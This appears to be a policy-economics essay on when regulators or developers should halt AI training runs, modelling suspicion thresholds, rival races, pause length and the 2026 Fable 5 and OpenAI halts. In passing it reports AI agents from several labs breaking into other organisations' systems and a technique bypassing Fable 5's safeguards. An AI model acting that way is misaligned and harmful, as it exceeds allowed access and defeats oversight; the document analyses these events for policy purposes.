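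Rinehart's argument is weakest against a law that only gives a regulator the power to order interim halts, because regulators can't keep a power in reserve unless they have it. Rinehart replies that they already have many powers, and cites consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal documents relevant to AI. He was partly right, since the government stopped Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without a new AI law. But it used export controls, which are a clumsy way to investigate a suspected breach and include no test for when to lift the restrictions.

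In the worked case, halting is better than continuing by 40. If one run in twenty comes under a 10% suspicion, and its developer would otherwise continue, the power to halt is worth roughly 2 per run on average. A law is worthwhile on this ground if it costs less than that per run, including the cost of any halts that officials order by mistake. Here the theory of options favours legislating early, because the law gives the regulator a choice it wouldn't otherwise have.

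### Losses on the first day

Some of these losses grow with the length of a halt, and others arise as soon as it begins. Write $F$ for the loss on the first day, $c$ for the loss on each day of the halt, and $t$ for its length in days. With a conclusive investigation, the suspicion threshold is

$$p > \frac{F + ct}{L}$$

Suppose the 10 in the worked case is the loss from a thirty-day halt, so that $c$ is a third. If the first day brings no extra loss, shortening the halt to six days lowers the threshold from 2% to 0.4%. If the first day brings an extra loss of 20, the same change lowers it only from 6% to 4.4%.

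First-day losses also make quick checks harder to justify. The one-day check described earlier was worthwhile at any suspicion above 0.2%, but a first-day loss of 20 raises that threshold to 20.5/250, or 8.2%. A regulator that responds to every weak alert with a one-day stop would then do more damage than one that waits for a stronger suspicion and stops the run for a month.

| Loss | When it arises | What would reduce it |
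|---|---|---|
| Unsaved work | At the moment of the stop | Saving the system's state first |
| Confidence of investors | Mostly when the halt becomes public | Fewer needless halts |
| Trust of users | On the announcement, then as they find substitutes | Exemptions for safe uses |
| Staff who leave | Slowly at first, faster after some months | Other work during the halt |
| Delayed benefits | Every day | A shorter or narrower halt |
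| A precedent for a ban | At the start, and with each extension | A definite test for resuming |

Publicity accounts for much of the first-day loss. If a developer's own safety team stops a run for an hour to check an alert, investors and customers don't need to hear about it, and $F$ is close to zero. $F$ is larger when a government order makes the news. This is a good reason to let developers handle weak alerts themselves, keeping records that an outsider can inspect later, and to reserve public orders for stronger suspicions.

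Once a halt has begun, the first-day loss should no longer affect the decision. A developer that would lose 20 on the first day should not halt at a suspicion of 4%, because its threshold is 6%. But suppose it halted at 10%, and early findings have since reduced the suspicion to 4%. If it would lose another 10 by waiting for a conclusive answer, it should stay halted, because it has already lost the 20 and the threshold for waiting is only 2%. A developer that restarted too soon and then had to stop again would lose the 20 twice.

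## What does a halt protect if rivals keep going?

Arrow and Fisher's planner controls the whole tract of land, so the land stays wild if the planner preserves it. An AI developer controls only its own work, so a rival may take the same irreversible step during the developer's halt. The developer would still have its own choice, but the world would have lost the choice.

A halt can therefore be worth more or less to the developer than to society. Its private option value is what the developer gains from being able to use the investigators' answer, counting only the developer's own gains and losses. Its social option value counts everyone's gains and losses, so it also depends on whether someone else would cause the same harm.

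### The worked case with a rival

Suppose that if the run is in breach, a share $r$ of the loss of 500 would come about through a rival even if the developer abandoned the run. With a conclusive investigation, halting is then worth

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times r \times 500 = 90 - 50r$$

The quasi-option value falls from 50 to $50(1-r)$, because learning the answer can now prevent only the part of the loss that depends on this developer. Continuing is still worth 50, so the case for halting fails once $r$ is above 0.8. The suspicion threshold rises from $g/L$ to $g/((1-r)L)$.

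A halted developer may also lose some of its lead. This loss is a sunk cost like those in the previous section, and the last column of the table shows how large it can be before halting is no longer worthwhile at a 10% suspicion.

| Share of the harm that a rival would cause anyway | Value of halting | Suspicion threshold | Largest affordable loss of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 2% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 4% | 15 |
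| 0.8 | 50 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | Never worthwhile | None |

The developer's incentives may differ from society's. If it had to pay for all the damage from its own run, halting would be worth 90 to it and continuing 50, even when $r$ is 1 and the halt protects nobody else. If it paid for none of the damage, it would gain 10 by continuing, even when $r$ is 0 and society would be better off by 40 if it halted.

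The relevant $r$ depends on what rivals would do after the investigators find a breach, not on what they are doing now. A published finding might persuade some of them to stop, which is a reason to publish it.

### When both developers reason this way

Suppose two developers are using the same suspect training method, and each faces the choice in the worked case. If the method is dangerous, a single loss of 500 occurs if one or both continue, and each developer counts the whole loss. If both halt, each can expect 90. If both continue, each can expect 50. If only one halts, it can expect 40 and the other can expect 50.

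Each developer therefore does best by doing what the other does. Halting is better for a developer that thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will halt too. But if a developer that continues alone also gains a lead worth more than 40, continuing is better whatever the other does. Both then continue and get 50 each, although each would get 90 if both halted.

### A race in which the danger cancels out

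Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme version of this race. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. The first to deploy pays $I$ and, if the AGI is safe, wins most of a prize $V$. The runner-up gets the remaining share $m$, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the AGI is unsafe, both states suffer a loss $D$. With a probability $\pi$ that it is safe, the two can expect

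$$\text{first to deploy} = (1-m)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{runner-up} = m\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines. When a state compares deploying first with coming second, the term cancels out, and the state deploys if

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2m)\pi}$$

Suppose the AGI is 90% likely to be safe, $I$ is 10, $D$ is 500, and the winner takes the whole prize of 50. Deploying first is worth $45 - 50 - 10 = -15$, and coming second is worth −50, so a rational state deploys even though it expects a loss. If $D$ doubles, deploying first is worth −65 and coming second −100, and being first is still better by 35.

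Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from about 11, where deploying first becomes better than coming second, to about 67, where deploying first becomes better than getting nothing. A planner who cared about both states would wait until the prize reached about 122, because they would count the loss of 500 twice.

In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race. A state that holds back from a first strike survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In the AGI race, holding back doesn't protect a state from its rival's mistake.

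The incentive to race is stronger if each state thinks it is the more careful one. A state that puts its own chance of building a safe AGI at 90% and its rival's at 80% expects an extra gain from going first of 10% of $D$, or 50 here. This gain grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the most worried state may race hardest.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. He proposes two measures to restore the value of waiting:

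- **Private liability.** A developer would post money before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan finds that a liability of $2D$ makes the race as cautious as the planner.
- **Prize-sharing.** A treaty would guarantee the runner-up part of the winnings. In the example, a share of about 45% is enough to match the planner's caution.

He thinks verification would help too, since a state that can see its rival is years away from deployment has no need to rush. But verification could backfire near the end of the race, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. He would therefore combine verification with prize-sharing.

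### How far the model applies

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state doesn't deploy, the other will. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability $q$, and that nothing is gained or lost if neither state deploys. Waiting is then worth $-50q$ in the example, so deploying, which is worth −15, is better only if $q$ is above 30%. The size of the catastrophe matters again. If $D$ is 1,000, a state should race only if its rival is more than 65% likely to deploy, and if $D$ is 5,000, only if its rival is more than 93% likely to.

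So a large shared danger does deter a state that has some doubt about its rival's intentions. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that study, the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

The model also doesn't calculate the value of waiting. The chance of a safe AGI rises with time spent on safety research, but Tan compares the two states' payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the best time to deploy for later work. He shows that a state would rather be first than second, but this doesn't rule out a gain from a month's delay while its rival is still far behind.

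Winner-takes-all is a strong assumption for today's AI models, since several companies sell similar ones. If the runner-up got 40% of the prize in the example, coming second would be worth −32 and going first −33, so the incentive to rush would disappear. The assumption is more plausible for the future system Tan is writing about, which would let its owner dominate every rival.

Tan's liability rule needs a correction. In his formula, the developer loses the money only if the AGI proves unsafe, but in the scheme he describes, it loses the money whenever it deploys without a certificate. A loss that is certain can be much smaller and deter just as well. In the example, the sum that matches the planner's caution falls from 1,000 to 100. This makes the scheme more practical, since Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

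He also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which is some evidence against this. But those stops lasted weeks, and OpenAI had reasons of its own to avoid another intrusion.

### How much lead a halt gives up

Estimates of the American lead over China differ. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. Researchers who measure the gap in time usually put it at several months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a range of three to six months, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could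 reach nine months as China loses access to rented chips. Both measures can be right, because a small difference in scores may take months to close.

The effect of a halt depends on whether Chinese laboratories would keep up their pace if American ones slowed down. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that the Chinese laboratories were six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. They follow partly by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and partly by copying proven methods and buying training data later at lower prices.

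The estimate rests partly on work by IFP, a think tank, which calculated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, though Chinese laboratories recover about half of it through distillation. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds roughly three months to the lead. American laboratories that permanently gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about three of the 13 months, or roughly a quarter.

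ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose "a chunk" of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limits computing power or AI-run research. If American laboratories instead held back finished models for longer, the real gap would probably stay the same or widen, because rivals would have less to copy. ByteDance's founder seems to see the same limit to copying. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying can close a gap but makes it hard to get ahead.

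This is reassuring about a slowdown by every American laboratory, but less so about a halt at one. If Anthropic stops, Chinese developers can copy OpenAI, which is only a few months away from Anthropic. Chinese developers may also come to depend less on American models, since Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but a pause in American work will slow Chinese developers less.

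The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated how much delay particular restrictions cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the project's median results for the restrictions Amodei discussed. During a waiting period, a developer can't use a new model for AI research.

| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
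|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, a single six-week delay to a model's initial training, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, and all these figures are very uncertain. They suggest that halting one activity can reduce a lead by much less time than the halt lasts. This is a weakness if the aim is to slow AI down, but an advantage for an interim halt, which is meant to find something out.

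80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If he is right and a lead of six and a half months is worth 100 in the units of the worked case, a halt that gave up a full month would lose about 15. That loss would just cancel the case for halting if a rival would cause half of the harm anyway. In that case, a two-week halt would lose about 7 and still be worthwhile.

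But the value of a lead may not fall steadily as the lead shrinks. If only the winner of a race gets anything, a developer loses almost nothing by halting unless a rival passes it, in which case it loses almost everything. A two-week halt would then do little harm to a developer that is six months ahead, but great harm to one that is ten days ahead.

Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume slowly only if China refused.

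### An option that several developers would share

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that this is not a call for a pause. Anthropic wanted to help build systems for checking that others had stopped, and expected to stop too if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve much less.

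Anthropic also explained why the option would be hard to create. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs have many other uses. Developers would also be strongly tempted to "defect quietly", since one that kept working during the pause could get ahead. Anthropic's own policy shows this pressure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, the company had loosened its safety pledge earlier that year and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

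The example with two developers shows how often inspectors would have to catch cheating. Suppose a developer that secretly continued would gain a lead worth 100 unless the other found out in time to resume work and prevent it. Keeping to the pause is worth 90, while cheating is worth 50 plus 100 times the chance of not being caught in time. Inspectors therefore have to catch at least 60% of cheating attempts in time to make cheating worth no more than keeping to the pause. If the lead is worth 400, they have to catch at least 90%.

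The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) objects that even reliable detection would not be enough, because nobody could enforce the agreement on a large, powerful state. In the example, though, the others can deter cheating without forcing the cheat to stop, by resuming their own work early enough to catch up. This deterrent fails if the cheat gets too far ahead first, which is a reason to keep any joint pause short until the checks have proved reliable.

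American antitrust law might also prevent AI companies from agreeing on a pause among themselves (Felstead, 2026). Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Trivium analyst Kendra Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

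### One developer's breach, or a hazard everyone shares

Much of this matters less when the suspected breach is specific to one developer. If thieves are copying a company's weights, or its agents have got into a hospital's computers, a rival's training run won't cause that harm. Then $r$ is close to zero, and the only added drawback of halting while rivals continue is the lost lead.

A hazard that several developers share does not always make $r$ high. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into other organisations, but each intrusion did its own damage, so stopping one company's agents prevented the damage those agents would have done, whatever the others did. A rival can make a halt pointless only when the harm happens once, such as when somebody publishes the first model that can help design a dangerous virus. Even then, the delay may give defenders some time.

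When any of several developers could cause a harm of that kind, halting only one on suspicion achieves little, and the evidence against it usually bears on the others too. An official with authority over all of them can order the same halt for each one that shows the same signs. None of them can then cite competition as a reason not to halt, and $r$ should include only the harm expected from developers the official has no authority over. For American officials, those are mostly developers abroad, who by most estimates are months behind, so a halt of a few weeks could still serve its purpose before they caught up.

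## How long should an interim halt last?

Most of the losses from a halt grow with its length, including the lead a developer gives up to its rivals. The calculations so far have mostly treated a halt as one period with a single finding at the end. In practice, investigators get results gradually, and after each one decision-makers can let the run resume, ban it permanently, or keep it halted to learn more.

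### Deciding again after each result

Statisticians have studied this kind of decision since the 1940s. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A factory inspector, for example, can pass or reject a batch after a few items if the results are clear, and check more if they aren't. According to *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (2015), the strength of evidence needed depends on how reliable the decision has to be, but the length of the test depends on the observations.

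Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) studied the general case, in which both wrong decisions and further observations cause losses, in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*. Ekström and Wang (2021) explain in *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* that when there are only two possibilities, such as breach and no breach, the best plan is to keep observing while the probability of a breach stays within a certain interval and to stop observing as soon as it leaves.

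To find this interval in the worked case, suppose that each month of halting costs 10 and lets investigators run one test. The test detects 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of lawful runs. The developer halts when it thinks there is a 10% chance of a breach, then waits for the result.

A clean result lowers the suspicion to 2.4%, and resuming is then worth $100 - 600 \times 0.0241 = 85.5$. If the developer instead ran a second identical test, and abandoned the run after an alarm, it could expect

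$$0.976 \times 0.9 \times 100 - 0.0241 \times 0.2 \times 500 = 85.4$$

It should therefore resume without the second test, even if that test cost nothing, because the result couldn't change the decision. An alarm would raise the suspicion only to 16.5%, and at that level the run would still be worth resuming, though only barely.

An alarm in the first test raises the suspicion to 47%. Resuming would now lose 182 on average, so the developer should abandon the run unless it can learn more. A clean second result would lower the suspicion to 16.5%, but the run would then be worth only about 1, so the second test is worth 0.6 on average. Another month of waiting costs 10, because the developer has to keep staff and computers available. If no other evidence is on the way, the interim halt should end in a final ban.

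A halted developer with suspicion $p$ can expect $80 - 190p$ from waiting a month for one last test. Waiting is better than resuming if $p$ is above 4.9%, and better than abandoning the run if $p$ is below 42%.

But looking only one test ahead can end a halt too early. Suppose there is also a third test, and the errors of all three are independent. After the alarm, the developer could test again, abandon the run if there is a second alarm, and otherwise test once more. The chance that the second result is clean is 57%. The suspicion would then be 16.5%, where waiting for one last test is worth 48.7. Continuing the halt after the alarm is therefore worth

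$$0.57 \times 48.7 - 10 \approx 17.8$$

This is clearly better than a ban, although the second test alone was almost worthless. If unlimited independent tests were available at this price, waiting would be worthwhile at any suspicion between about 3.5% and 75%.

In practice, repeated tests are seldom independent. If a harmless habit of the model set off the alarm, the same test will probably set it off again, and a repeat that always gives the same result adds no information. So investigators who want to extend the halt by another month after an alarm need a different kind of evidence, such as chip purchase records if the alarm came from a test of the model's behaviour.

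The developer should ignore losses the halt has already caused, just as it should ignore the first-day loss. A long investigation isn't in itself evidence against the AI. In the single-decision-maker model in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), the current probability already summarizes all past evidence. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* proves that, in a symmetric version of Wald's test, the time taken to decide gives no information about which hypothesis is true beyond what the decision itself gives.

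### Risk from time and risk from progress

A pause can also give researchers time to make AI safer, in which case there is no single finding to wait for. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models how long such a pause should last and when it should start. The model covers a leading AI developer from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The developer divides its growing computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

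The danger has two sources. **State hazard** is the risk per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. **Step hazard** is the risk of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan compares them to the dangers of a climbing expedition, where each day spent high up is risky and so is each stretch climbed. The chance of catastrophe per month is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

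Here $F$ is capability, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\dot F$ is the speed of progress. The state hazard is $h$, the step hazard per unit of progress is $k$, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to $S$ halves the danger. Adding up $\lambda$ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

Suppose reaching the next level of capability has a step hazard of 0.1, and the model in use adds 0.02 a month. The total hazard is 0.2 if the developer takes five months and 0.3 if it takes ten, because the step is just as dangerous and the existing model is in use for longer. Slowing down reduces the risk only if safety researchers make good use of the extra time.

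Gan proves that if safety research achieves nothing, permanently limiting the share of computing power for capability research increases the risk. In a numerical scenario, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A complete pause can instead lower the risk, because computing power keeps growing and the developer later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. Even if nobody learns anything, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This result fails if the danger of a step grows more than proportionally with speed.

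An interim halt on training alone likewise removes only the step hazard. Each month of investigation adds to the risk if customers keep using the suspect model. Taking the model offline makes a longer halt much less dangerous, though it may still be expensive.

### Whether to learn first or pause later

A month of pause is worthwhile in Gan's model if

$$mA - w > 0$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in the month, $A$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the hazard of keeping the existing model for that month. At the start of the scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to an $A$ of 1.386. With the usual share of computing power in safety research, $m$ is 0.086 and $w$ only 0.002, so the month is worth 0.117. It lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 72%.

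The value of a month of halting falls as development proceeds and becomes negative at month 15.9 of 18. By then the existing AI system is already dangerous, and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. Learning first is best in this version of the model because safety knowledge keeps its full value for all later AI systems, and early research is as productive as late research.

A later pause can be worth more if neither assumption holds. Researchers may learn more from a stronger model, and methods developed on a weak one may stop working as models change. The table gives Gan's results for a 12-month pause that shifts computing from capability work to safety research.

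| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

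Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where it gains just three points. Waiting also leaves people exposed to the models that come before the pause. If a regulator has promised to keep the monthly risk below some ceiling, a late pause can't make up for an earlier violation.

If only the risk of catastrophe matters, the best pause of this kind lasts either no time at all or as long as the lead over rivals allows. When all knowledge survives, this is because the danger of waiting and the benefit of learning shrink in the same proportion during the pause, so if one month is worthwhile, so is the next. This result doesn't carry over to an interim halt, because investigators run out of useful tests and every month also has an economic cost.

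### What the scenario assumes

Gan uses the model to test whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power in safety research, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The deadline gives them 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 months of allowed delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

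Gan's proposed policy puts all computing power into safety research for a year and then follows the original development path. Computing power quadruples in that year, so following the path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and most of the rest can continue to go to safety research. The policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

At that lower productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed and the assumed productivity. Customers get no AI services until month 30, so they lose all of the services' value in the first two years and 13% of it over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the version of the policy with the smallest loss of services would need only 7.5 months of learning. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, and the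 risk of catastrophe would be about 8%.

Gan acknowledges that these inputs are judgments rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the figure behind the assumed productivity, a reduction in risk to about 40% under strict safety rules. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, and the median risks in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, not 75%. (Lower risks would leave the 57% and 69% unchanged if the ceiling came down in proportion.) The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period does and that the developer follows the rules. The fall from 75% to 8% therefore follows from the assumptions and is not evidence that a year's pause would work.

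The rule $mA > w$ doesn't depend on these figures. It resembles the rule for an interim halt, since both compare the value of what will be learned in the next month with the loss from waiting that month.

### Expiry, renewal and stepwise release

The expected length of an investigation can decide whether to halt at all. In the worked case, a halt with the 80% test is worth 71, and continuing is worth 40 plus 10 for each month the investigation takes, so halting is better only if the result arrives within 3.1 months. A conclusive investigation raises the value of the halt to 90, which extends that limit to five months.

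An order should therefore have an expiry date, set for when investigators expect their result and no later than the end of the longest wait that would have justified the halt. This is compatible with Wald's tests, which have no fixed end, because the investigation can continue past that date. When the date arrives, someone must decide again whether to halt, and whoever wants to extend the halt must justify doing so.

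The order should also state what happens if nobody decides whether to resume. At a 10% suspicion, resuming is worth 40 and abandoning the run is worth nothing, so the halt should lapse by default. If the suspicion is above 16.7%, the run should stay stopped.

Renewal of a halt should depend on a specific finding that investigators expect to make. A request for another month could state which test they will run, how often it is wrong, and what they will recommend after each possible result. If they would recommend the same thing whatever the result, the regulator should refuse the extension. This would rule out an extension for the second test after a clean result, but allow one for a further test after an alarm if that test draws on different evidence.

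**Stepwise release** lets a developer resume part of an activity while the investigation continues. Suppose a developer can restart the run for a month without outside access, and investigators can run the same test at the end of the month. The restricted run earns 5 but does damage of 20 if the run is in breach. If the probability of breach is $p$, the developer gains 5 and loses $20p$ on average compared with staying halted, so the restricted run is better when $p$ is below 25%. If one more test is available, the best choices are as follows.

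| Suspicion | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 3.8% | Resume fully |
| 3.8% to 25% | Run in restricted form and test |
| 25% to 42% | Stay halted and test |
| Above 42% | Ban the run for good |

For example, an alarm followed by a clean result leaves a suspicion of 16.5%. A full restart is then worth 1, another month of complete halt is worth 48.7, and a restricted restart is worth 50.4.

A developer can take such a step sooner if it can easily reverse it. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2024) models a buyer who can study an unfamiliar product before buying it and later exchange it for a familiar one, for a fee. The option to exchange leads the buyer to put less effort into studying the product first. The buyer decides sooner when the fee is small and is more inclined to choose the familiar product when it is large. By the same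 logic, a developer can restore access through its own servers on weaker evidence than it would need to publish the weights.

The regulator has to keep watching after the restart. In *Regulation with experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) study activities that people test before adopting, keep learning about afterwards, and withdraw once enough bad news accumulates. (This Henry is not the author of the 1974 paper.) Developers may object that they can't plan if a regulator might reopen the case at any time. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) work out when a regulator should commit not to re-evaluate an activity that is costly to undo. The case for such a promise seems weak where a regulator can switch a model off in minutes, but stronger where thousands of businesses have rebuilt their systems around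 it.

### Changing the plan midway

A regulator may keep extending a halt because each extension looks reasonable in isolation. Suppose investigators promise a result in a month, then ask for another month each time the deadline arrives. At a 10% suspicion, waiting a month for the 80% test is always better than resuming, by 71 to 50. After five months the halt has lost 50, and nobody who had known this at the start would have ordered it, because continuing would have been worth 90. The past losses are sunk and don't count against another month, but the missed deadlines do, because they suggest that the next estimate is also too optimistic.

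Officials may also bear more blame for one kind of mistake than for the other. If an official lets a dangerous run resume, everyone will know who allowed it, while hardly anyone notices the loss when a lawful run stays stopped. Take an official who counts the gain from a lawful run as 10 instead of 100. After a clean test, at a 2.4% suspicion, resuming is worth

$$0.976 \times 10 - 0.0241 \times 500 \approx -2.3$$

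Extending the halt looks better to this official than the restart the original plan required. Having someone else decide on renewals would help only if that person also had to answer for the benefits lost.

A regulator may be tempted to lift a halt too early when the developer controls the evidence. Suppose the regulator announces that a run will stay halted until the developer hands over its logs. If the logs never arrive, the regulator has to choose between resuming the run, which is worth 40 at a 10% suspicion, and banning it, which is worth nothing. A regulator that considers only what happens next will resume the run. If the developer expects this, it has no reason to hand over logs that might incriminate it. Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose speed limit is meant to avoid this problem, add that a regulator may lose the will to follow through as a technology grows.

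The threat becomes credible if the regulator treats a refusal as evidence of a breach. If 80% of developers in breach would withhold their logs, and only 10% of lawful ones would, a refusal raises the probability of a breach from 10% to 47%, as an alarm does. A ban is then better than resuming, so the regulator no longer has a reason to back down. The order can also pause the countdown to its expiry while a developer withholds records, so that the developer can't outlast the halt by stalling.

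## What did the AI halts of 2026 cost, and what did they reveal?

In 2026 the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some AI activity because of a suspected danger. These are the closest real equivalents to the halt in the worked case. Nobody can measure their gains and losses exactly, but we can compare what people suspected, what they stopped and for how long, what they learned and lost, and whether the activity resumed unchanged.

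### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then reported a way to get around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The government's order of 12 June applied to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It became a complete halt because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, AI companies now have to consider whether they need controls to check nationality.

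Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the order gave no details of the concern, that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that the bypass was narrow. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

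The review that followed supported Anthropic's main point. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These were the company's own tests, but the government lifted the order on 30 June. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

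Irreversibility is a fairly weak argument for this halt. Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's servers, so the company could have withdrawn it on any later day, and each extra day of use risked only that day's harm. Withdrawing it also prevents little if other models give the same answers. In the worked case, where a 30-day halt loses 10, a 19-day halt would lose about 6.3. The suspicion threshold would be 1.3% if only Fable 5 could cause the loss of 500, but 12.7% if other models would cause nine-tenths of that loss anyway.

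A better argument for the halt is that a narrow bypass might be the first sign of a broad one. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a bypass that exposed all of those abilities in Fable 5 would have created a danger that no rival's model posed. The investigators could check whether this bypass exposed them all, and concluded that it didn't.

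They could have tested a copy while the public kept using the model, so taking it offline only limited harm during the tests. Anthropic might have limited that harm with less disruption by sending doubtful security requests to an older model, roughly as it does now.

Customers still had Anthropic's other models during the halt, so they lost only the difference in quality. That difference probably mattered most to the partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it lost.

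Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Even before the halt, many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. The false flags continue, although Anthropic can reduce them by improving the classifier. That seems like a lot to lose for blocking something that other models would do anyway.

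### OpenAI's August pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. By then nobody doubted that the July break-ins had happened, and the suspicion was that models still in training might do something similar.

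On 18 August OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said in a later post that the pause "did not halt all research".

Much of the work OpenAI reported from this period was repair. It isolated risky workloads more strictly and, for models above a certain capability, extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. It also studied how the models behaved in the smaller runs before starting the largest one. The planner in Gans's model learns about AI similarly, by adopting a little of it first.

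OpenAI described the loss only as "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave a figure for the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. The monitoring is a lasting condition of resuming, and over many runs it could easily cost more than a two-week pause.

Running costs make it harder for a safeguard alone to justify a halt. In the worked case, a safeguard that costs 5 to operate has to work in more than a quarter of breaches, compared with more than a sixth if it cost nothing to run.

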